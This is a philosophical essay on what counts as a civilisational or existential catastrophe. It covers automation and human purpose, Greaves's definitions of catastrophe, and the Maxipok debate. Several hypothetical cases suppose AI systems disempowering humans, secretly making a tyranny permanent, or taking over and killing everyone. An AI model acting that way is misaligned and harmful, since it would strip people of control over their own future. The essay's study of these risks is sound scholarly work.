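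Whether Jonas would condemn case 6 depends on what he meant by "genuine". He rejected the idea that people become more genuine as history goes on. In a passage de Oliveira quotes, he wrote that genuine man "is always already there", in his greatness and his wretchedness, because he is free and responsible for what he does. By that standard, people in case 6 are still genuine. Jonas also worried about drugs and brain stimulation that would make people content without their having achieved anything, and thought that each such short cut would take away some of a person's dignity. So people in case 6 would stop being genuine if they took a pill for contentment, or if engineers redesigned them never to feel useless.

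The foundations of Jonas's duty are also disputed. He himself said it had to rest on metaphysics, because there is no logical contradiction in letting humanity end. A 2013 dissertation, *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, calls his argument that humanity ought to exist "ultimately untenable", though it tries to repair part of it. If his duty to preserve life is that hard to prove, a duty to preserve a particular kind of life will be even harder to prove.

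The writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1944) argued in *The Abolition of Man* that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including later generations. Contraception, for example, gives people control over whether and when later people will exist. Lewis thought that if each generation also learned to shape its children's characters, one age would come to dominate all the others, and a few hundred people within it would rule over billions. The last generation would be the weakest, because it would live with the decisions of all the generations before it.

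In case 6 the dominant generation is the one that hands its work to AI. Its children grow up in a world where nobody needs them to do anything, and they had no say in that. Every generation makes choices like this for its children to some extent. Parents who moved to the city, for example, deprived their children of a village childhood. Lewis feared something worse, a class of "conditioners" who had stopped believing in any values beyond their own impulses and could make people into whatever they liked. Case 6 can happen without such people, so his argument better describes the version of case 4 where AI teaches people to approve of its own teaching.

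In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do depends on others living after them. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no one dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler expects many people would lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer research is the obvious example, since its results take decades to arrive, but he suspects people might also find less point in writing novels or studying history.

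He concludes that people who think they care mostly about themselves and those close to them rely heavily on the existence of strangers not yet born. In the same book, Susan Wolf replies that people facing the end would still have good reason to comfort one another, so the collapse might be less complete than he expects. Neither ran an experiment, and it would be hard to design one.

In case 6 there are future people, so Scheffler's condition holds. But a cancer researcher in that world has lost her reason to work, because a machine will find the cure within hours. This suggests that her reason depended on more than humanity's survival. She also needs later people to be better off for what she did, or at least to continue it. Someone attached to humanity for its own sake, as Scheffler and Frick are, could be delighted that the species continues and still feel this loss.

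### Lives in which nothing depends on effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a world where technology has solved every practical problem, and distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines do all paid work, and people spend their time on activities such as getting fit, learning languages, decorating their homes and bringing up children. In the deep kind, people no longer need to do these things either. A drug provides all the benefits of exercise, an implant supplies the language, and a program chooses a couple's curtains by predicting their taste better than they can. A robot may be more patient than a parent at bedtime. Bostrom suggests that few people who look forward to a life of leisure have thought about the deep kind, because they imagine leisure as full of activities that still accomplish something.

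In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher calls part of this the severance problem, in which automation cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. This can happen even with very good activities, such as relieving poverty or discovering how the universe works, where the outcome matters so much that it would be selfish for people to insist on doing the work themselves.

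In 2023 Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and said she was more distressed than that risk alone would explain. Even if everyone survives, she expects AI to end or badly disrupt much of what she likes about the world, including writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, and friendships where each person can be of use to the other. She does not trust the replacements to be good or the changes to be reversible.

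In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed existential risk, where everyone dies, suffering risk, where everyone wishes they were dead, and ikigai risk, named after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Under ikigai risk, people are alive and safe but have nothing to contribute to a world that contains superintelligence. He did not say how likely this was or how much worse than ordinary boredom it would be.

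In a 2011 paper on robots that care for the sick and elderly, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that caring for others is also good for the carer, because it is largely how people learn patience and empathy. A son may look after his confused father less well than a robot would and still need the practice. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares current AI to a mirror that reflects the human past, since developers build it from records of what people have already said and done. She fears that people who let it write and judge for them will lose confidence in their ability to decide what sort of people to become. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, similarly describes a humanity "not dead but diminished" by the loss of judgement, critical thinking and chance discoveries.

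Vallor's version of the worry has an advantage over Grace's because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling sad. If people became less patient and less kind, that would be a loss even if they enjoyed themselves. But this loss is less clearly part of case 6, because the people there treat one another decently. If they still do so without needing to care for one another, they must have learned it some other way.

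### Whether the fear is only a preference for what people are used to

People tend to like whatever arrangement they already have. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect this tendency. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease a quantity needs to explain why the present level happens to be about right.

Someone who thinks it would be bad if less depended on human effort can be asked whether it would be good if more did. Abolishing washing machines and antibiotics would make doing laundry and nursing a child through pneumonia matter more, but almost nobody wants that. It is suspicious if the right amount of dependence on human effort happens to be the amount that exists in the objector's own lifetime.

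A decent reply to the reversal test is that a person can consistently welcome every reduction in human work so far and still object to reaching zero, just as someone can be glad to see friends less often but not want to stop seeing them. The washing machine left people plenty of other things to do that mattered. The test works poorly against objections to crossing a threshold. It does show that the objector should say roughly where the threshold lies, which people who fear for human purpose rarely do.

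The history of industrialisation also counts against the fear. About 40 per cent of American workers worked on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. The farmers' great-grandchildren became electricians and radiographers, and hardly any of them want to go back, though a farmer in 1900 might have thought that a people who didn't grow their own food had lost everything that made them who they were. The transition was often horrible. The earnings of British handloom weavers fell by more than half in the first decades of the nineteenth century, and many who had learned the trade as boys never found work as good. But few people today would call the disappearance of hand weaving a catastrophe for civilisation.

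The recovery was possible because machines took over one kind of work and people were still needed for others. The weaver's grandson could work in an office because no machine could yet read a letter. In Case 6 people cannot move to other work, because AI does all of it better, including any new work that people invent. Industrialisation is therefore good evidence that cultures can adapt to losing particular occupations. It is much weaker evidence that they can adapt when there is no other occupation to move to and people have to find purpose in things that nobody else needs done.

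### Games and other chosen challenges

People who no longer need to work might find challenges in games. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she chooses to use a club. Suits thought that in a utopia where nobody needed to do anything, only games would be left, and they would be enough. He imagined a man who works on scientific questions that computers have already answered, and who doesn't look up the answers for the same reason that people don't read the solution to a crossword first.

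Danaher builds on this. He thinks that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, and that people would be better off without them if they had an income. In games they can still set themselves difficult goals, acquire real skill, belong to a team and admire one another. The severance problem does not arise, because the player can only achieve her goal by playing.

Bostrom accepts that a solved world would have less of some kinds of purpose, and describes five things that could still make life in it good:

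- pleasure, which could be far greater and more constant than today;
- experiences with rich content, such as understanding a deep truth or contemplating something beautiful;
- activities that people do for their own sake;
- artificial purposes, which people give themselves or one another, as in games;
- purposes that come from culture and from relationships with other people.

The last two answer the worry best. An artificial purpose may feel flimsy if people can drop it whenever it gets hard, but they can bind themselves, as a climber does when she promises her team not to use oxygen. With advanced technology, they could also alter their own motivation so that they cared about the outcome. Purposes of the last kind need no such devices. Their tasks resist automation because who does them is part of the task. If a dying woman wants her grandson to sing at her funeral, a machine with a better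 voice can't do it for him. A family that keeps a feast in memory of its dead has to keep it themselves.

Suits ends his book with a doubt about his own utopia. The hero fears that most people would find their lives not worth living if they believed they were only playing games. The funeral song is a better reply to this doubt than golf, because the grandmother wants something her grandson can give her. It may also answer some of Grace's fears about friendship, because people who are no longer useful to each other as advisers or nurses can still want each other's company.

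It is uncertain how much of a person's life could be filled by tasks that people want other people to do. Those tasks also depend on that preference lasting. For example, a grandmother who has talked to an AI companion for 30 years might prefer its singing to a person's.

### What happened to chess and Go

People kept playing chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, helped by a pandemic and a popular television drama, although many of these accounts are surely inactive. Programs now play far better chess than any human, but most fans still prefer to watch humans.

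In the board game Go, the change came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), studied how professionals played before and after the match. They analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. Using a superhuman program to simulate 58 billion patterns of play, they compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen.

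Human players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman game-playing programs appeared. Professionals also made moves with no precedent in the records more often, and the quality of these new moves rose. This counts against the fear that people stop thinking once a machine does it better. But the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and some of the improvement probably comes from memorising what the programs recommend, so a move that is new in the record of human games may still have come from a program.

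It also measures how well people play, not what playing means to them. Lee retired in 2019 because, he said, even if he became the best human player, there would be an entity he could not beat. He later said that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his whole world. Lee was trying to find the best way to play Go, and AI had made him redundant for that purpose, but it took nothing from a club player who wanted an absorbing evening with a friend.

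That difference limits what we can learn about case 6 from board games. Most people who play chess play it for its own sake, so a better machine could not take away their reason to play. A surgeon works for the sake of a patient, who should choose the machine if it is better. The results from chess and Go are therefore encouraging for musicians, athletes and cooks, but we can learn very little from them about surgeons, engineers or cancer researchers, unless these people can learn to do something else for its own sake.

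### What happens to people without work

The best-known study of a community without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel reported in a 1933 book that the villagers had more time to read than ever, yet loans from the village library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men dawdled in the street and could hardly account for their days. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people several things besides money, including a timetable, regular contact with others, a shared purpose and a position in society.

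More recent research confirms that unemployment and distress go together. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser's *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of those with jobs. If losing work caused the whole difference, a billion people losing their work would mean 180 million more people with such problems. The gap was smaller in richer and more equal countries and in those with better unemployment benefits, which suggests that much of it comes from poverty and insecurity.

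In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same weekly sum without work, or neither. Paid work improved psychological wellbeing, mainly among men. Money alone did not, even though it was more than twice their recent earnings. This is the best evidence that a comfortable income would not be enough in case 6. But there is very little else to do in a refugee camp, while the people in case 6 can choose from everything a rich and free society offers.

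A German study, *Changing Identity* (2014) by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, points the other way. It found that people who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement became markedly more satisfied with life, even though they still had no work and their days were much the same as before. The likely reason is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If so, unemployment hurts people partly because they fail to meet a standard that others still meet, and this part of the harm would fade in a society where no one worked.

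People in the village of Marienthal became apathetic after losing their work, even though nearly every family was in the same position and nobody had much reason to be ashamed in front of the neighbours. But they were also hungry, and they expected to work again. Nobody has studied a population that was rich, secure, respected and permanently without anything useful to do. Aristocrats and pensioners come closest, but both have lived in societies where other people's work mattered, and pensioners can look back on their own past work.

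Without such evidence, some researchers have asked for opinions. Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) reports the views of about 300 technology experts, canvassed between December 2024 and February 2025. Sixty-one per cent thought that AI would change what it means to be human in a deep or even revolutionary way within ten years. Half expected the changes to be about equally good and bad, 23 per cent mostly bad and 16 per cent mostly good. When asked about 12 human traits separately, more of them expected harm than benefit in nine, including people's sense of identity and purpose. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The experts were not a random sample, and knowing how AI works does not give them special knowledge of how people find meaning. Their answers show that the worry extends well beyond a few philosophers, but add little evidence that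 it is correct.

### Case 6

Case 6 could involve three losses, which should be judged separately. The first is to people who have already built their lives around their work. A 50-year-old midwife whose patients now choose a machine has lost something that income can't replace. The same would happen to hundreds of millions of people within a few years, and some would start drinking heavily or sit at home like the men of Marienthal. A bad enough transition could be a civilisational catastrophe even if their grandchildren were happy. The evidence on benefits, equality and retirement suggests that a rich and decent society could keep the harm well below that level. For example, if it introduced the machines over 40 years instead of five, most midwives could finish their careers.

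Whether the second loss is a catastrophe depends on what comes afterwards. Suppose the midwife's grandchildren sing at funerals, climb mountains without oxygen, argue about history and look after each other because they want to. Their culture differs enormously from hers, as hers did from a medieval village's, but it has its own standards of success and people who try to meet them. She can reasonably mourn, but it would be wrong to call this a catastrophe. The grandchildren's contentment alone would not settle the question, because they might have come to want less, but they are free to test this by forbidding AI in a few towns for some years.

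The third loss is the one that a free society may be unable to repair. Books and films can record how a boatbuilder held his tools, but they are a poor substitute for ten years of working beside someone who corrects one's mistakes, and they can't supply neighbours who need the boat. Once the last people who took part in a practice have died, their descendants may be able to copy its movements without recovering what it was for. The loss would then be permanent even in a society where nothing is locked in, and the error-correction argument would fail at its last step.

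Practices often die out without ruining a civilisation, and a society can protect the ones it cares about most. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild a wooden shrine every 20 years, partly so that each generation learns from the last. They also have a religious reason for the work, so a machine that could do it faster would not make them redundant. A free and wealthy society that saw the danger in time could also keep surgery, boatbuilding and many other practices alive, although it would have to find people who wanted to spend their lives on them.

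So case 6, as first described, is not a catastrophe, but it would become one if the old practices disappeared beyond recovery and nothing took their place, so that most people spent their lives as the Crow woman did, without understanding what they were living for. This could happen even if they were free, rich and in charge. That version is also a counterexample to the view that lasting influence over an open future is enough, though a weaker one than case 5, because no one knows whether people with so much freedom would fail to find something else worth doing.

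## What a loss must be measured against to count as a catastrophe

The people in case 6 have lost something their great-grandparents had. They still live better than almost anyone in history, though perhaps worse than they would have if AI had developed differently. People who disagree about whether their situation is a catastrophe may be making different comparisons. Much of the dispute about catastrophe, even about extinction, arises because people don't state which comparison they are making.

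### What people compare extinction with

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's comparison on the public. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second gap thought extinction uniquely bad.

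Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction and have a long future. A fourth described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression. The table shows the share of each group who thought extinction uniquely bad.

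| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| A wonderful long future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, most people seem to have judged each catastrophe by the deaths it caused. Far more people thought extinction uniquely bad when they read about a wonderful future than when they read only about a long one, so the quality of the future made a difference beyond its length. Quality may not explain the whole difference, because people who read about the wonderful future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever.

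The American and Oxford studies were the team's own replications, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that most people think extinction within a century would be bad, with 66 to 70 per cent saying so in samples from the United States and China. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. But the paper's five studies mainly concerned how likely people think extinction is and how much priority they would give to preventing it.

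Opinion surveys show that people judge the same event differently depending on which future they have in mind, so a definition of catastrophe needs to specify one. Surveys can't establish which future is the correct comparison.

### Greaves's four approaches

Greaves examines four ways to define an existential catastrophe. The simplest equates it with human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction can count. From an impartial point of view, she also sees no catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, gives way to machines that are equally intelligent and sentient, or moves to other planets. She therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Bostrom's definition lacks the word "sentient", so under it humanity could survive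 as unconscious machines.

Even this version omits outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord describe an inescapable tyranny that lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the damage happened when the tyrants took over.

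The other three approaches therefore include any event about as bad as premature extinction. That benchmark is useful only to people who think premature extinction is enormously bad. Someone who holds an equivalence view would see little wrong with a painless extinction, and so needs another benchmark. Greaves leaves open what it should be.

One of these approaches counts an event as a catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Nobody can apply this test with certainty at the time, because a tyranny that looks permanent may collapse. The test can also classify a small act of kindness as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a woman helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later one of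 those people founds a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds this result a little strange but perhaps acceptable, since nobody could have known that the woman should act differently.

She also considers counting only the harm within the event itself, as people count the deaths in a tsunami as part of the tsunami. But most of the harm of a permanent tyranny occurs in the centuries after the takeover, so this would exclude the kind of event the concept is meant to cover.

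Another approach uses expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. It is hard to decide which probabilities to use and what it means for an event to change them. Suppose people under a new dictatorship think it has an 80 per cent chance of falling, and that the future is worth 100 if it falls and nothing if it doesn't. The expected value is 80. Then they discover that AI has secretly made the regime permanent, and the expected value drops to 0. The discovery now looks like the catastrophe, although it only revealed what AI had already done.

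Greaves avoids this by considering only what an event would bring about, not what it would be evidence for. Discovering that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. Events that are already known raise a further problem. If the takeover happened in 2010, an estimate made in 2023 already reflects it, so the takeover no longer lowers that estimate. One solution is to judge the takeover by the probabilities people assigned just before it happened.

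The remaining approach, which most writers on existential risk use, defines catastrophe as a loss of potential. Greaves distinguishes three meanings of the word:

- Potential could be the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, and a tyranny with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow would leave this kind of potential intact.
- It could be the expected value if humanity acts as well as it possibly can. But a permanent tyranny is a catastrophe precisely because people in it will not act that way.
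- It could simply be expected value, in which case the approach adds nothing new.

Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of the future's expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed nearly the same definition in 2015, but without requiring permanence. They had noticed that Bostrom's definition leaves it unclear whether a tyranny counts if humanity has a slight chance of escaping it. People have the same reasons to prevent such a tyranny as any existential catastrophe, but if humanity did escape, the loss would not have been permanent.

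### An event that cuts expected value from 40 to 10

Suppose humanity's future has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 100 and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is 40. If a small group then seizes power and the chance falls to 10 per cent, the expected value falls to 10, even though a future worth 100 is still possible.

The loss is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Greaves suggests 90 per cent as the threshold for a "large fraction" but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The takeover is a catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold but not at 90 per cent, which would require the expected value to fall below 4.

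If potential means the best future that is still possible, it was 100 both before and after the takeover, so the takeover was not a catastrophe. Someone who measures catastrophe by lost potential could reply that a future with a one-in-ten chance is not realistically within reach. But that reply makes potential depend partly on probability, and they would have to say how unlikely a future must be before it stops counting.

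If actual value matters, nobody knows yet whether the takeover was a catastrophe. Suppose the takeover can prevent a good future but never cause one. Then there is a 10 per cent chance that the future will be good despite the takeover, a 60 per cent chance that it would have been worthless anyway, and a 30 per cent chance that the takeover prevented a good future and was therefore a catastrophe.

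Expected value is the most useful measure for people who have to decide what to prevent, because they must act before they know how history will turn out. An event that removes three-quarters of the value they could reasonably expect is worth great efforts to stop, even if things might still go well.

The definition works less well for gradual losses. Suppose people hand over one decision after another to AI, and each handover lowers the expected value by 9 per cent. After 15 handovers it has fallen from 40 to just under 10, but no single handover comes close to either threshold. Greaves considers a version that compares the chances at two dates instead of judging a single event. That version would count the 15 handovers together, but she leans towards a different one for other reasons.

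### A world that never had better prospects

If a world's expected value had been 10 all along, its people would have the same prospects as the people who lived through the takeover, but those prospects would never have fallen. Under the definitions based on expected value, no catastrophe would have happened in that world.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord would probably accept this, because they find it more natural to talk about events than about things that never happened. If life could have arisen on a planet but didn't, they prefer to say that the planet missed something good rather than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. They call an event that greatly raises expected value an existential eucatastrophe, and suggest the origin of life as an example. The world that starts at 10 would have one if its expected value rose to 40. They add that Bostrom's definition compares the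 world with the most optimistic future it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe would count as a catastrophe.

Their view is persuasive for missed opportunities, but much less so for people who suffer. Suppose a society has always kept slaves, and every slave was born a slave. None has lost a freedom she once had, and the society's prospects never fell. Slavery there is just as terrible as in a society that introduced it last year. The slaves are worse off than they would be if their owners freed them, which the owners could do tomorrow.

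The digital minds in case 5 are in the same position, because they may have suffered ever since people created them. The definition of a civilisational catastrophe therefore has to include some losses measured against what people could have done instead. This comparison should apply only to grave wrongs, because otherwise every society that could have been better would count as a catastrophe.

### Whether the loss has to be permanent

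Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than could be expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. She suggests that a definition of catastrophe might still exclude this case by requiring permanence, because the dangers that worry researchers in practice aren't short bursts of suffering. The narrower definition would focus attention on those likelier dangers, without implying that the sadist's victims matter less.

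In a less extreme case, AI systems run the world for a thousand years, during which people live comfortably, and humans then regain their influence. Suppose, to make the loss as large as possible, that those years are worth nothing. Humanity has then lost 0.1 per cent of its future if it would otherwise have had a million years of equal value ahead of it, but two-thirds if it would have had only 1,500. Nobody alive during the thousand years could know which fraction was right.

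The 0.1 per cent is a thousand years, in which 100 billion people would be born if the population held steady at eight billion and people lived for 80 years. That is close to the usual estimates of how many people have been born so far. Comparing what these future people would lose with a million-year future may help someone decide which risks to work on, but it doesn't show whether they lived through a catastrophe.

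That depends partly on the sense in which their disempowerment was reversible. If people could have voted in any year to take back control, they never lost the power to govern themselves. But if no generation could have regained control, and it returned only because the AI systems eventually broke down, 40 generations had no say in their common future. That loss is a civilisational catastrophe for much the same reasons as case 3, but it is not an existential one. An existential catastrophe must be permanent, because the term is meant for losses that nobody can ever make good.

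### The six cases under each definition

The table is based on the assumptions that humanity had good prospects before each case began and that suffering and self-government both matter a great deal. "Potential" here means the best future still possible. The last column gives the verdict already reached on each case.

| Case | Extinction of intelligent, sentient life | Loss of actual value | Loss of expected value | Loss of potential | Civilisational catastrophe |
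|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unconscious machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Conscious successors | No | No | No | No | Depends on how much human culture they keep |
| 3. Comfort without influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Shaped wants | No | Depends on what people come to want | Yes, if nothing could make them want a change | No | Yes, if nothing could make them want a change |
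| 5. The uncorrected error | No | Yes | Depends on how likely a correction was | No | Yes |
| 6. The lost point | No | No | No | No | Only if the old practices are gone for good and nothing replaces them |

The first column says "no" for case 2, unlike this report's working definition, because Greaves counts successors who are intelligent and sentient.

The definitions differ most on case 5. Its people could stop the suffering at any time, so they can always still achieve the best future. But the suffering never ends, and the loss of actual value is enormous. Expected value gives an answer between the two. When people first created the digital minds, an observer might have thought that such a free and well-informed society was almost certain to discover its mistake, and so might not have lowered their estimate of expected value much.

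Measuring catastrophe by the best future still possible has a serious weakness. By that measure, a society could waste every good opportunity it has and torment billions of beings without suffering a catastrophe, as long as it remained able to stop.

### Maxipok and the futures in between

Bostrom advises maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", a rule known as Maxipok. The rule treats a barely acceptable future and a superb one alike. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

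Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to nothing, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action like this into two parts:

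change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and V is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 means without the action and 1 means with it. If bioterrorism is the only danger and V₀ is 1, the world government changes expected value by:

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Under Maxipok, only the gain of 0.01 counts, so the world government is the better choice. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes this choice as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse". The world government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5 per cent.

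Maxipok would be good advice if nearly every likely future were either almost worthless or close to some very high value, and no human action could lead to a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many plausible futures lie along a continuous range of value.

Dichotomy might be true because any civilisation that is good enough will gradually become nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls everything. He might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind. The value of his world would then depend on what he happened to want.

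Dichotomy might also be true if value had a fairly low ceiling, so that most decent futures came close to it. But it is hard to believe that there is a similar limit to how bad a world can be. If a solar system full of torture became ten times as large, it would plausibly be ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Unless the probability of that worst future were below one in 10²², human survival would have negative expected value. Someone with this theory of value might have reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

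The best use of resources may be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it are worth much. MacAskill and Assadi call this imaginary best product "valorium". In favour of the idea, they cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. One piece of evidence against the idea is that people's sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

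MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of one's life, and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. If the best possible experiences were much more than a thousand times better than the best anyone has now, the three days would be better. Most people would probably find that hard to accept, though this may be because they can't imagine such experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about valorium.

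They think Dichotomy would probably fail even if valorium existed, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If those who produce valorium hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future will be worth about 30 per cent of the maximum. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories, one on which every future is worth either 0 or 100 and one on which all values between 0 and 100 are equally likely. That person would put a 40 per cent chance on a future worth between 10 and 90. This assumes that both theories measure value on the same scale, which is disputed.

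A supporter of Maxipok could also argue that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, because everything else fades over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument would support preventing only the end of human-originating civilisation. An AI takeover that killed every human would not count, since the machines would continue the civilisation. Maxipok's supporters would then have to drop one of their main concerns. MacAskill and Assadi also think lasting effects can start small. A dictator who secures ten years in power might use them to secure another 20, and then have AI that keeps the regime in place indefinitely.

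*Against Maxipok* proposes working instead on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. A commenter on the paper's EA Forum copy replies that Maxipok may still be a valuable rule of thumb, even if it is false as a strict principle. That is a fair defence, and close to how Bostrom first presented Maxipok. But a rule of thumb that works well in most situations can still give bad advice about the world government.

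If MacAskill and Assadi are right about the range of likely futures, a yes-or-no test of catastrophe leaves out most of what matters. With a threshold of a 50 per cent loss, an event that cuts expected value from 40 to 21 is not a catastrophe, while one that cuts it to 19 gets the same label as extinction. Anyone comparing policies should therefore estimate how much each would change expected value, not just whether the result counts as a catastrophe.

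A single scale of total value can also give very different futures the same score. One future might score 60 because people left most of the galaxies empty, and another because billions of happy lives outweighed the misery of millions of slaves. We can tell them apart by asking whether anyone has suffered a grave wrong on the scale of a civilisation.

### Pressman's objection to "doom"

A wide definition can also mislead by giving very different outcomes the same name. Pressman complains that people ask for one probability of "doom" when the word covers at least seven things. These include people feeling useless because machines surpass them at everything, the loss of a utopia without death that some had hoped for, a human population that shrinks because machines do the work and the fighting, and extermination by a new species. He says people respond to all of these as if they were facing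 death.

He thinks the confusion distorts policy. Suppose someone in 1900 had put the chance of "doom" from the greenhouse effect at 20 per cent. That estimate alone would not have justified a ban on industrial machinery, because the case for a ban would also have depended on what kind of harm was likely, how soon it would come and what the ban would cost. Similarly, someone who gives a 12 per cent chance of "doom" from AI may mainly expect widespread loneliness and unemployment, so the figure alone can't justify measures designed to prevent extermination.

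Anyone who uses the answer to this question to argue for a policy needs to know what the policy would prevent. Some people defend the question as a quick way to find out whether someone takes the danger seriously, and it may serve that purpose.

The objection also applies to "civilisational catastrophe", since the term covers both a permanent tyranny and the suffering of digital minds in case 5. These outcomes have different victims and need different remedies. Keeping AI under human control might prevent the tyranny but would do nothing for the digital minds. The term is still useful for asking whether a condition is sufficient to avoid catastrophe, because any catastrophe that happens while the condition is met shows that it isn't. It would be a poor basis for a single probability or plan.

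### The utopia in "potential"

Critics of the word "potential" think it assumes a disputed picture of the ideal future. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, the word makes glorious posthuman futures obligatory rather than merely possible, so that anything less is a catastrophic failure. The chapter quotes Torres, who once defined an existential risk as anything that permanently prevents humanity from using a large part of its "cosmic endowment of negentropy", roughly the universe's usable energy, to create astronomical amounts of value. Torres has since become a prominent critic of such thinking, and has warned that the promise of so much future value could seem to justify harming people alive today.

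In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the dominant framework for studying existential risk, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", relies on moral views that most people do not share. They recommend separating the study of how humanity might go extinct from theories about the value of the far future.

The critics also object to what the definition leaves out. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy* responds that people who commit genocide try to eliminate some ways of being human for good, which looks very much like a permanent limit on what humanity can become. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already suffered many of the hardships other people dread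 from climate change, including the collapse of ecosystems and cultures.

Bostrom can answer that he was sorting risks by their size and permanence, not ranking the victims' suffering. But a genocide that destroys a people and its way of life is a civilisational catastrophe even if the rest of humanity then prospers for a million years.

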